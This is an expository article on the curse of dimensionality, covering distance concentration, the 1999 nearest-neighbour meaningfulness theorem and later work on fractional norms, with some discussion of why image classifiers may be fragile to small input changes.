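# The curse of dimensionality: why Euclidean distance loses meaning in high dimensions and how this bears on fragile classifiers

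## What changes when a space has many dimensions

The curse of dimensionality refers to several difficulties that appear when data have many coordinates, the numbers that describe an item. The number of coordinates is called the dimension, written d. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Many methods in statistics and machine learning treat two items as similar when their points are close together, but our intuition about closeness comes from spaces where d is 2 or 3. Much of that intuition fails when d is in the hundreds or thousands. Distances between unrelated points become almost equal, and changes too small to notice in any one coordinate can add up to a large change in a sum over all of them.

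Researchers have asked whether these facts explain why image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes, often fail on pictures that someone has altered very slightly, even when they are very accurate on ordinary ones. One view is that the geometry of high-dimensional space is enough to cause these failures, and the other is that it causes them only in combination with the way engineers build and train the networks.

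### Bellman's grids

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, which deals with decisions made in stages. An extract from its preface in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* describes a system whose state is a list of numbers, such as stockpiles and production capacities, and a planner who chooses at each stage how to transform it. Trying every possible sequence of choices soon becomes hopeless. Bellman (1954) had already written of the "price of excessive dimensionality".

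A grid with ten values along each of d axes has 10^d points, which is 100 for two axes and ten billion for ten. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, noted that with 100 values per variable, a table for three variables has a million entries, more than any computer of the time could hold in fast memory. Instead of storing the table, they proposed storing a polynomial that approximates the function. For five variables, the table would have 10^10 entries, while the polynomial has 252 coefficients at degree 5 and 3,003 at degree 10. This works only if a low-degree polynomial fits the function well. Bellman's curse applies in full when we can assume almost nothing about the function, and any structure in the problem may weaken it.

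The same arithmetic affects learning from examples. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, imagine a classifier that must tell cars from bicycles after seeing five pictures of each. One measurement, such as the amount of red, probably won't separate the two groups. Adding enough measurements will, but the ten examples become exponentially sparser as the number of measurements grows, and a rule that separates them perfectly may then misclassify a new picture.

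### Where the volume lies

Suppose that data points evenly fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that we predict a value at one location by averaging over nearby points. A smaller cube with side s contains a share s^d of the points, so capturing a share r requires a side of r^(1/d). To capture 1% of the points, the side must be 0.1 at d = 2, 0.63 at d = 10 and 0.955 at d = 100. At d = 100, the smaller cube covers 95.5% of the range of every coordinate, so the average is hardly local. Lecture notes from FAU, the university of Erlangen-Nuremberg, apply the formula to a cube containing one observation in a thousand, whose side grows from 0.03 at d = 2 to 0.5 at d = 10.

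Increasing the sample tenfold with each added dimension does not quite keep the nearest data point as close. George Mason University's *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* gives the median distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1 to the nearest data point. This distance rises from 0.067 with 10 points in one dimension to 0.091 with 10,000 points in four dimensions.

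The largest ball that fits inside the unit cube has radius 1/2, and it fills less of the cube as the dimension d grows. It fills 79% of the square and 52% of the ordinary cube, but only 0.25% at d = 10 and about 2 × 10^−70 of the cube at d = 100. Bandeira and colleagues derive the volume of a ball of radius R as π^(d/2) R^d / ((d/2) Γ(d/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The gamma function eventually outgrows any fixed number raised to the power d, so the volume of a ball of any fixed radius tends to zero. For radius 1, the volume peaks at d = 5. At d = 3,072, a ball needs a radius of about 13.4 to have the same volume as the unit cube.

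In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a fraction ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 0.05, the outer 5% of the radius therefore contains 14% of the volume at d = 3 and 99.4% at d = 100. Cubes have a similar property. A point in the unit cube lies within 0.01 of the surface if any of its coordinates is below 0.01 or above 0.99. Each added coordinate is another chance for this to happen, and with 100 coordinates it happens for 87% of points.

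Textbooks seem to disagree about how much of the cube's volume lies in its corners because they mean different things by a corner. Bandeira and colleagues count any place whose distance from the centre is of the order of √d, and they place most of the volume "in its corners". Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, counts only a small cube at a vertex, finds almost no volume there and describes it as gathering near the middles of the faces. A random point's coordinates differ from the centre's by a mean square of 1/12 each, so its distance from the centre is about √(d/12), which is 16 at d = 3,072. Its distance from the nearest vertex is also about 16, because the mean square difference is again 1/12, and the middle of the nearest face is about as far away. So a typical point, though close to the surface, is far from the centre, the vertices and the middles of the faces.

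### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

If two arrows of length 1 point in random directions, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If we turn the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1/√d. That is 0.58 at d = 3, 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.018 at d = 3,072, where the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by about one degree. *Recurrence in Sequence Space* (2026), a paper on genetic sequences, contains the matching result for the angle itself, which has a mean of 90 degrees in every dimension and fluctuations that shrink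 as 1/√d.

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another. If we allow each angle a small error of ε, the number becomes exponential in ε²d, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Choosing the directions at random produces such a collection with high probability.

Suppose a classifier's output depends on one direction in a d-dimensional input space. A random change to the input moves it along that direction by only about 1/√d of the change's length, or 1/55 when d = 3,072, while a change aimed along that direction moves it by the full length. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist deliberate changes.

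### The distance between two random points

Now take two points at random in the unit cube, each coordinate an independent draw from the range 0 to 1. In a single coordinate the difference between the two values has a mean square of 1/6 and a mean fourth power of 1/15. The squared difference therefore has mean 1/6 and variance 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is the sum of d such terms. Means always add, and variances add because the coordinates are independent, so the squared distance has

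mean d/6 and variance 7d/180.

*Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) gives equivalent formulas for a cube of any size.

At d = 3,072, the squared distance has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 10.9. The distance itself is close to √512, or 22.6. When a number x changes slightly, its square changes by about 2x times as much, so we get the standard deviation of the distance by dividing 10.9 by twice the distance: 10.9 / 45.3 = 0.24. The general formula is √(7d/180) / (2√(d/6)). The d cancels, so the standard deviation is √(7/120), or about 0.24, whenever d is large.

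| d | Typical distance | Spread | Spread as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.29 | about 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 (a 224 by 224 colour image) | 158 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

Distances between points in the cube can range from 0 to √d, which is 55.4 at d = 3,072. Yet nearly all random pairs lie between 22 and 23.3 apart. A pair at distance 20 would be only 12% closer than average, but about eleven standard deviations below the mean. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value. *Visibility phenomena in hypercubes* (2022) uses this law to explain why the distance divided by √d tends to 1/√6.

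Distance concentration is the shrinking of the differences between distances, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions d grows. The absolute spread need not shrink, because it depends on how the data are scaled. Wegner drew 100 points whose coordinates each follow a bell curve with variance 1 and measured the distances between them. The average distance rose from 4.41 at d = 10 to 447 at d = 100,000, close to the predicted √(2d), while the variance of the distances stayed around 1. On a sphere of radius 1, the absolute spread does shrink. *Limit theorems for the distance between two random points in $l_p^n$-balls* (2025) shows that the distance there approaches √2, with a spread of about 1/√(2d). In both cases the relative spread falls as 1/√d. A nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored point closest to a query, depends on this relative difference, and a 1999 theorem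 gives conditions under which the nearest and farthest points end up at almost the same distance from the query.

### Norms, classifiers and decision boundaries

Euclidean distance is one of several ways to measure how far apart two points are. Each applies a norm, a measure of a vector's size, to the differences between the points' coordinates. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the differences. The L2 norm, which gives Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. All three belong to the family of Lp norms, which raise the absolute values to the power p, add them and take the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit as p grows.

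These measures differ greatly when d is large. If each of 3,072 coordinates changes by 0.01, the L-infinity size of the change is 0.01, its L2 length is 0.55 and its L1 size is 30.7. Some authors instead report the mean squared error per coordinate, which is 0.0001 here. If every coordinate of a 224 by 224 image changes by the same amount, the L-infinity size and the mean squared error are unchanged, but the L2 length grows to 3.9 and the L1 size to about 1,500. A statement that a classifier withstands changes "up to size 0.5" is therefore meaningless unless the norm is given, and the choice of norm can alter the result of a comparison between small and large images.

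A classifier assigns a class to every point of the input space, including the vast majority that resemble nothing recognizable. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, so its boundary is flat, forming a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. A neural network's boundary can take almost any shape. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The examples that first drew wide attention were photographs with changes too faint for a viewer to see. The perturbation size is the size of the change, measured in a stated norm. The size of the smallest change that succeeds is the distance from the input to the nearest wrongly classified point.

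The distance from a point to a decision boundary is a different quantity from the distances in the table. The change of 0.01 per coordinate has an L2 length of 0.55, about 2.4% of the typical distance between two random points in the cube. A picture changed this much is still far from any other picture, but it may well have crossed a decision boundary. Distance concentration describes how points lie relative to one another. How close they lie to a boundary also depends on where the classifier places it, so concentration alone doesn't show that they are close to one.

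### Concentration of measure

One such argument starts from concentration of measure: for many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the probability lies near *every* set that has substantial probability. Bandeira and colleagues prove a case of this for the unit ball, with any direction chosen as north. For large d, the share of the ball's volume farther than p from the equator is at most (1/p) exp(−(d − 1)p²/2). With p = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this bound is about two parts in a million, half of it on the northern side. The southern half of the ball has probability 1/2, and all but about one millionth of the volume lies in it or within 0.1 of it. This holds only when the dimension is large. At d = 100, roughly 30% of the volume is still farther than 0.1 from the equator.

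The direction of north was arbitrary, so the result holds for every half-ball. On the sphere, the ball's surface, it also holds for any set that covers half the area, however irregular. This is because, among all such sets, a hemisphere has the smallest share of the sphere close to it, a fact that goes back to Paul Lévy.

Distances on a high-dimensional sphere concentrate, meaning that the distance from a fixed point to a random point is almost always close to its median. Half of the sphere lies at or below the median distance from the fixed point, and almost every point on the sphere is within a small step of that half. A step changes the distance by at most its own length, so the distance almost never exceeds the median by much. The same reasoning applied to the other half shows that the distance almost never falls far below the median.

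A classifier's error set is the set of inputs it gets wrong. If the error set has substantial probability under a distribution with this property, then almost every input lies close to an error, whatever the classifier's design. But not every high-dimensional distribution has the property. If the data form two tight clusters, far apart, with half of the probability in each, then each cluster has substantial probability but half of the data is far from it. Photographs of different kinds of object might be distributed like that.

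### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The calculations so far assume that the data fill the space evenly or that their coordinates vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not vary independently. It therefore helps to distinguish the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates used to record the data, from the intrinsic dimension, the smaller number of independent ways in which the data vary. A 32 by 32 colour picture of a white disc that can appear anywhere on a black background has an ambient dimension of 3,072 and an intrinsic dimension of 2, because the disc's horizontal and vertical position determine the value of every pixel. Mathematicians often model such data as a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension inside the larger space.

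Extra coordinates do not make distances more concentrated if they only copy existing ones. If each point is made by drawing ten independent numbers between 0 and 1 and copying each about 307 times to fill 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance between two points is about 307 times the squared distance between their original ten-number lists. Distances and their spread both grow by a factor of about √307, so the relative spread stays at 19%, as for d = 10, instead of falling to the 1.1% found with 3,072 independent coordinates.

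*Recurrence in Sequence Space* points out that the dimension d can be estimated from the variance of the angles between points in a sample, because for random points on a sphere this variance falls in proportion to 1/d. The estimate is reliable only if the points are roughly independent and evenly distributed over the sphere, which is usually uncertain for real data.

Practical experience fits the idea of a low intrinsic dimension. The course notes *Example: Handwritten Digit Data* describe a nearest-neighbour classifier that performs well on images of digits, although the unit-cube calculation implies that the nearest stored image should be hardly nearer than the rest. The notes suggest that the digits can be represented, at least approximately, in far fewer dimensions, where the classes separate well, so comparing distances between the full images works about as well as comparing distances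 in that smaller space.

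## The 1999 nearest-neighbour study: when all points are almost equally far away

In the 1990s, many database researchers worked on similarity search, in which a user supplies an item such as a photograph and a program looks for the stored item most like it. The program describes each item by a list of d numbers, such as the amounts of different colours in a photograph, and treats the list as a point in d dimensions. It then returns the nearest neighbour of the query, which is the point for the user's item. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that for many kinds of data, the nearest and farthest stored points become almost equally distant from the query as d grows, so the nearest neighbour is no longer a useful answer.

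Suppose the nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and most other points are at 10.1. Distance between lists of colour amounts is only a rough guide to whether two photographs look alike, so we probably can't tell from a 1% difference which stored photograph is the better match. This situation is common in high dimensions, but in a plane it requires a contrived arrangement, such as data points spread around a circle with the query at its centre.

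### Unstable queries and the theorem

Beyer and colleagues call a query unstable for a given ε > 0 if most data points lie within 1 + ε times the distance from the query to its nearest neighbour. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the nearest neighbour is at distance 20, the query is unstable if most points lie within a distance of 22.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a query and n data points, chosen at random and independently of one another. Let D be the distance between the query and one data point, and let p be any positive number. For Euclidean distance p = 2 is convenient, because it removes the square root. Dividing D^p by its average, E[D^p], gives a ratio that averages 1. The variance of this ratio, or relative variance, is

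Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])².

If the relative variance tends to 0 as d grows, then for every ε > 0 the probability that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

tends to 1. This is stronger than instability, since it covers all the data points and not just most of them. For two random points in the unit cube, the relative variance of the squared distance is (7d/180) / (d/6)² = 1.4/d, so the theorem applies.

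The proof starts with Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with mean 1 and variance v differs from 1 by more than t with probability at most v/t². If v tends to 0, so does this probability for any fixed t > 0. The probability that at least one of the n data points has a ratio off by more than t is at most n times as large, and it also tends to 0 because n is fixed. So with probability tending to 1, every ratio lies between 1 − t and 1 + t, and the largest value of D^p is at most (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the smallest. Taking the p-th root gives a bound on the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest, and this bound is below 1 + ε if t is small enough. Beyer and colleagues use a more general limit theorem instead of multiplying by n, and their printed proof omits the p-th root, a slip that does not affect the result.

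The argument works for any non-negative quantity D and any whole-number index d. Geometry enters only through the condition on the relative variance, so the theorem applies only to data that meet that condition.

### The number of points stays fixed

The theorem holds for any number of data points n, provided n stays fixed as d grows, which is a mild restriction in practice. Suppose a million points are spread evenly in the unit cube at d = 3,072. Their distances from a typical query average 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, slightly less than for independent pairs because all the distances share the same query. The extremes of a million such distances lie about 4.9 standard deviations from the average, so the nearest point is at about 21.5 and the farthest at about 23.7, a difference of 10%. At d = 300,000 the difference is about 1%. Collecting a million times more data would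 widen the gap only a little, because the extremes would still lie only about seven standard deviations from the average.

The contrast between near and far survives only if the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension d. Beyer and colleagues give the example of data at the 2^d corners of the unit cube. Queries become stable when there are nearly 2^d data points, because some data point then probably occupies the query's own corner or one next to it. At d = 100, that would take about 10^30 points.

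### Which data meet the condition

In the simplest case, the coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution, and the result follows from the law of large numbers. Beyer and colleagues contrast this with data on a diagonal line, where all coordinates of a point are equal. Adding copies of a coordinate only rescales the distances, so their relative variance stays the same however many dimensions there are. It is 1.4 if the common value is uniform between 0 and 1.

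Between these extremes, distances can lose their contrast even when the coordinates are correlated. In one of the study's examples, the i-th coordinate is half of the previous one plus a new random number drawn uniformly from 0 to √i. All the coordinates are correlated and their variances keep growing, yet the relative variance tends to 0. The same holds for points spread uniformly over the surface of the unit cube, whose coordinates are not independent either.

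Another example has independent bell-curve coordinates with shrinking variances, 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1/i for the i-th. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the later coordinates eventually outweigh any fixed number of early ones, and the condition holds. But convergence is very slow. The relative variance is still 0.12 at d = 100 and 0.034 at d = 10,000, while the unit cube reaches these values at about d = 12 and d = 41. If the variances shrank as 1/i² instead, their sum would be finite and the relative variance would settle at 0.8, so the contrast would never vanish. The theorem therefore does not give a dimension at which nearest neighbours stop being useful.

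### Simulations and an image database

To measure how quickly contrast disappears, Beyer and colleagues generated a million points in up to 100 dimensions and averaged the ratio of farthest to nearest distance over 1,000 queries. For independent coordinates, uniform between 0 and 1, the ratio was on the order of 10 million in one dimension. It was six orders of magnitude lower in 10 dimensions, and in 20 dimensions the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest. The correlated data with growing variances behaved almost identically. Points on a two-dimensional plane, whose coordinates were all fixed combinations of the same two random numbers, kept the high contrast of one- or two-dimensional data however many coordinates they had.

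From these results they concluded that the distinction between nearest and farthest can blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. That fairly describes the loss of contrast compared with two or three dimensions. But a ratio of four to one is still far from equality, and whether that much contrast is enough depends on how well distance tracks the similarity the user cares about.

The study's test on real data used about 13,500 images. Each image was represented by a colour histogram of 256 numbers, reduced to 64 by principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For 15% of queries, at least half of the database lay within three times the distance of the nearest neighbour. When the reference was the tenth-nearest neighbour, used because image searches usually return several results, this was true for 50% of queries.

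These images kept far more contrast than independent coordinates would. If 13,500 points were spread evenly in a 64-dimensional cube, half of them would lie within about 1.4 times the nearest neighbour's distance from a typical query. For 85% of the image queries, the radius containing half of the data was more than three times the nearest neighbour's distance. Beyer and colleagues wrote that their real data sets behaved similarly to the simulated ones, which seems too strong a claim for the image data. They said only that "perhaps" its nearest neighbours were meaningful.

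Beyer and colleagues also criticized how researchers tested search methods. Many databases use an index, a tree of nested regions that lets a program skip regions too far from the query. When the nearest point is hardly nearer than the others, the program can skip very few regions. From published measurements, Beyer's team estimated that reading the whole database from start to finish would be faster than using two well-known tree indexes, the SS-tree and the R*-tree, in every reported case at d = 10. This estimate assumes that reading the data in order takes 15% as long as fetching the same pages in scattered order. *Theory of nearest neighbors indexability* later proved that, for a broad class of data with unstable queries, almost all known indexes of this kind do no better than a full scan as d grows.

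### Queries that fall inside a cluster

Beyer and colleagues cautioned that nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions. If the database contains an exact copy of the query, the nearest distance is 0 and the answer is clear. The answer is also clear when the data's intrinsic dimension is low, as in the simulation with points on a plane, provided that nearest neighbours are meaningful in that lower-dimensional space.

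The exception most like classification is data in tight clusters, with a query that falls inside one of them. Points in the query's own cluster are then nearer than all others. Distances within that cluster are still almost equal, so a search should return the whole cluster instead of its closest member. If the query falls between clusters, the theorem applies to the clusters, and all of them may be about equally far away.

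Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, worked out when this exception holds. They considered data from several Gaussian clusters, in which the points follow a bell curve around a centre. As d grows, squared distances within a cluster approach one value, and squared distances between two clusters approach another. If the second value is larger than the first by a constant factor, the nearest neighbour of a query lies in the query's own cluster with probability tending to 1. Round clusters of the same width meet this requirement if the distance between their centres grows at least as fast as √d, which happens when each new coordinate adds the same amount to the squared distance between the centres.

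They tested this on ten artificial clusters with 10 to 500 dimensions, moving the centres apart as d grew. The 250 queries came from the same clusters as the stored data, and their program found each query's two nearest neighbours by searching one cluster, a tenth of the data. In this test the program was given the true centres and widths, but it performed almost as well when it had to estimate them from a sample of well-separated clusters. When the centres were only two standard deviations apart at every d, the program had to read a larger share of the data as the dimension rose.

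### The converse theorem

Theorem 1 leaves open whether distances can become almost equal while the relative variance stays large. Durrant and Kabán (2009) address this question in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. They assume that the sample is large enough for the average E[D^p] to lie between the smallest and largest sampled values of D^p. Under this assumption, they prove that if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to 0. Equivalently, distances keep some contrast in arbitrarily high dimensions whenever the relative variance does not tend to 0.

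Each sampled D^p and the average lie between the same two extremes, so if the extremes are almost equal, each D^p must be almost equal to the average. The last step of the argument infers a small variance from values that are almost always near the average. This needs a further condition, because a very rare and very large value can keep the variance high. Suppose D^p is close to its average except with probability 1/d, when it is √d times the average. Once d is large, a sample of fixed size almost never contains such a point, so its distances look equal, but the relative variance stays near 1. The step is valid if, for example, D^p never exceeds a fixed multiple of its average.

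Writing D^p as a sum over the coordinates shows what the relative variance depends on. The variance of a sum of d terms is the sum of d² covariances, one for each ordered pair of terms, including each term with itself. The squared average is also a sum of d² products. When the coordinates are independent, only d of the covariances differ from zero, so the relative variance shrinks roughly as 1/d. In the example where each coordinate contains half of the previous one, the correlation fades quickly along the chain, so the number of sizeable covariances again grows only in proportion to d. On the diagonal line, all d² covariances are sizeable and contrast survives, as it does when a substantial share of all pairs of coordinates vary together.

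Durrant and Kabán applied this to a standard statistical model in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. For a single factor y and a query at the origin, the relative variance of the squared distance tends to

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + N/S)²,

where N/S is the limit of the total noise variance divided by the sum of the squared weights. Let the factor and the noise both follow a bell curve with variance 1, and let the factor enter a share r of the coordinates with weight 1 and the others not at all. The formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/r)². This is 0.5 when every coordinate contains the factor and 0.017 when one in ten does. If the number of informative coordinates stays fixed while d grows, r tends to 0 and the contrast vanishes. Their simulations with 25,000 points showed the same pattern.

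When Durrant and Kabán chose the weights at random between 0 and 3, contrast persisted even with hundreds of hidden factors. This happened because all the weights were positive, so every coordinate contained a multiple of the same sum of factors, and that sum accounted for about three quarters of the factors' contribution to the coordinate's variance. Adding factors did make the contrast disappear when the factors were independent and their lists of weights were perpendicular to one another.

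They also compared three sets of gene-activity measurements with four collections of texts, in which each document is represented by its words. Both kinds of data have thousands of dimensions. In the most concentrated set, 25 samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, half of the other samples were within 1.29 times the distance to the nearest neighbour (1.67 times the squared distance) for every sample. Earlier work had found this set exceptionally hard to classify. In a set of brain tumours, the factor for squared distance was 2.33, and a nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of about 30%. Distances between texts varied much more, and search methods had long worked well on texts.

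The comparison fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that concentration made the gene data difficult. The gene sets had between 25 and 72 samples, while one of the text collections had 1,740 documents. More points generally bring the nearest neighbour closer and so increase the contrast. Small samples also make classification harder for reasons unrelated to distance.

### Relevant and irrelevant coordinates

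In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) argued that researchers often confuse two problems. One is that distances differ little from one another. The other is that some coordinates are irrelevant to the classification, meaning that their values do not differ systematically between the classes. Either problem can occur without the other.

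For example, suppose there are two classes, and in both, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with variance 1. The difference between two points of the same class has variance 2 in each coordinate. The square of this difference has mean 2 and variance 8, so the squared distance over d coordinates has mean 2d and a spread (standard deviation) of √(8d). If the classes have different averages, the squared distance between points of different classes is larger on average, by the sum of the squared differences between those averages in each coordinate. This sum is the signal, and we can measure it in units of the spread.

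If the class averages differ by 2 in each of ten coordinates and are equal in the rest, the signal is 10 × 2² = 40 regardless of the number of dimensions d. At d = 100 the spread is 28, so the signal is 1.4 spreads. At d = 10,000 the spread is 283, so the signal is only 0.14 spreads. The 9,900 added coordinates carry no information about the class, but their random differences still contribute to the distance.

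Now suppose the averages differ by only 0.2, but in every coordinate. The signal is 0.04d, which is 4 at d = 100 and 400 at d = 10,000. The spread grows only as √d, so the signal rises from 0.14 spreads to 1.4. The table also gives the chance that, for a random query, a random point of its own class is nearer than a random point of the other class, compared with 50% for guessing.

| d | Ten coordinates differ by 2: signal in spreads | Own class nearer | All coordinates differ by 0.2: signal in spreads | Own class nearer |
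|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 85% | 0.14 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 55% | 1.4 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | about 50% | 14 | over 99.9% |

Distance can therefore lose or gain meaning as the dimension grows, and it can gain meaning even while the contrast stays tiny. When the classes differ by 0.2 in every coordinate, points of different classes are only about 1% farther apart than points of the same class, at every d in the table. But the random variation around this gap shrinks as d grows, so at d = 1,000,000 the ranking of points by distance separates the two classes almost perfectly, even though almost every query is unstable with ε = 0.05.

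The two goals also require different numbers of relevant coordinates. If each relevant coordinate contributes the same difference, the gap between the classes stays a fixed percentage of the distance only if the number of relevant coordinates grows in proportion to d, but the ranking improves as long as that number grows faster than √d. For example, going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions multiplies the spread by ten, so the ranking improves if the number of relevant coordinates grows more than tenfold.

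Houle and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with 10 to 640 dimensions, mostly 10,000 points in 100 clusters. They varied how many coordinates were relevant to each cluster and filled the others with uniform noise. In every series the nearest distance grew much faster than the gap between nearest and farthest, the usual sign of lost contrast. They scored each ranking by a measure equal to the chance in the table, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. When every coordinate was relevant, distances could separate the clusters better as d rose. When only ten were relevant, the average score at d = 640 was below 0.6, even for a modified distance based on the neighbours that two points share. On three real sets of digit and object images, with 64 to 649 dimensions, distances within and between classes overlapped only moderately.

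Whether small contrast causes trouble also depends on how a program uses the distances. Houle and colleagues point out that a search for the ten nearest points needs only the order of the distances, whereas a search for all points within a fixed radius needs a well-chosen radius. In the two-class example at d = 10,000, distances within a class average 141 with a spread of about 1, so increasing the radius from 137 to 147 would change the result from almost no points to almost all of them.

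The same distinction matters for outlier detection, which looks for points that do not fit the rest of the data. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) objected to using the term "curse of dimensionality" for distance concentration, irrelevant coordinates and slow computation alike. In a tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, they took 100,000 points spread evenly in the unit cube and added one point with the value 0.9 in every coordinate. This outlier became easier to detect as d grew. Its typical distance from the other points exceeds the typical distance between two ordinary points by 1.1 spreads at d = 10 and by 3.5 spreads at d = 100.

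They then kept d at 100 and gave the outlier its unusual value in only some of the coordinates, and ordinary random values in the rest. If ten coordinates are unusual, the outlier's typical distance from the other points is only about 0.4 spreads above normal, because random variation in the other 90 hides the difference. Deleting the irrelevant coordinates in advance would solve the problem if they were the same for every point, but different outliers may be unusual in different coordinates. A program that does not yet know which points are outliers therefore cannot tell which coordinates to delete.

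## Other distance measures, hubs and search over embeddings

The 1999 theorem applies to any distance measure whose relative variance vanishes as dimension grows, but some measures may lose contrast more slowly than others. Database researchers therefore asked whether another measure would separate near points from far ones better than Euclidean distance does in high-dimensional data.

### The gap between farthest and nearest

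Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, measured contrast as a difference instead of a ratio. They placed the query at the origin, drew the coordinates of the data points independently from one distribution, and worked out how the gap between the farthest and the nearest point changes with d. Under the Lp norm, the expected gap is eventually proportional to

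d^(1/p − 1/2).

For L1 the exponent is 1/2, so the gap grows as √d. For L2 it is 0, so the gap approaches a constant. For p ≥ 3 it is negative (−1/6 at p = 3), so the gap shrinks to zero.

Like the squared distance, a distance raised to the power p is a sum of d independent terms, so it grows in proportion to d and its relative spread falls as 1/√d. Taking the p-th root makes the distance itself proportional to d^(1/p). The root also multiplies small relative differences by 1/p, but this factor does not depend on d, so the relative spread still falls as about 1/√d. Multiplying the distance by its relative spread gives an absolute spread proportional to d^(1/p − 1/2). The table applies this calculation to two random points in the unit cube.

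| p | Spread at d = 100 | Spread at d = 3,072 | Share of distance at d = 100 | Share of distance at d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 236 | about 40,000 | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 13 | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.065 | 5.3% | 0.96% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 0.90% |

Hinneburg and colleagues concluded that nearest-neighbour search in high dimensions is meaningless for p of 3 or more, while L1 and L2 distances may still reveal important properties of the data. The theorem does not support such a sharp division, because whether the gap between the nearest and farthest distances grows or shrinks depends on the units. For example, dividing the L1 distance by d gives the average difference per coordinate, which ranks the points in the same order, but its gap shrinks as 1/√d instead of growing as √d. As a share of the distance, the gap is independent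 of the units and falls as 1/√d for every p.

Their own remedy was to choose, for each query, the coordinates in which the data cluster most clearly around it, and to measure distance only in those. This does not depend on the norm, and it addresses the problem of irrelevant coordinates, which no choice of p can remove.

### Norms with p below 1

In 2001, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, turned to the relative contrast, which is the gap divided by the nearest distance. For points spread evenly in the unit cube, with the query at a corner, they showed that for large d it is proportional to

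√(1/(2p + 1)) / √d.

Contrast falls as 1/√d for every p, but at any given d it is higher for smaller p. They also compared the two most common norms, L1 and L2, on sets of ten random points. L1 gave more contrast in 85% of the sets at d = 2 and in 98.2% at d = 100. Since lowering p from 2 to 1 helped, they tried values below 1. They called the resulting measures fractional distance metrics and reported that these could significantly improve k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters.

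Lowering p can raise contrast to at most about 2.2 times that of Euclidean distance (p = 2). The factor √(1/(2p + 1)) in the formula is 0.45 for p = 2, 0.58 for p = 1 and 0.71 for p = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0. Dividing the number of dimensions by five gives the same gain, so at d = 3,072, a distance with p near 0 has about as much contrast as Euclidean distance at d = 614.

Distances with p below 1 violate the triangle inequality, so a detour can be shorter than the direct route. With p = 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (1 + 1)² = 4, but going through (1, 0) takes two steps of length 1. Search methods that use this inequality to skip distant regions no longer work.

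A smaller p does not always increase contrast either. François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007), in *The concentration of fractional distances*, gave a counterexample to the general belief that fractional norms concentrate less than the Euclidean norm. For a simple example, suppose the logarithm of each coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1, so that most coordinates are moderate and a few are very large. For a query at the origin and large d, the relative spread of the distances is about 3.7/√d under L2 but only 1.1/√d for p = 0.5. L2 gives more contrast here because squaring gives more weight to the few very large coordinates.

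Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, examined whether lowering p further as d grows would preserve contrast. They considered vectors with independent, identically distributed coordinates whose large values are sufficiently rare. For each p, the probability that a vector's size differs from its typical value by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with d. For a broad class of distributions, including the uniform distribution and the bell curve, they proved that one exponential rate holds for all p at once, so no choice of p prevents concentration, even if p shrinks as d grows.

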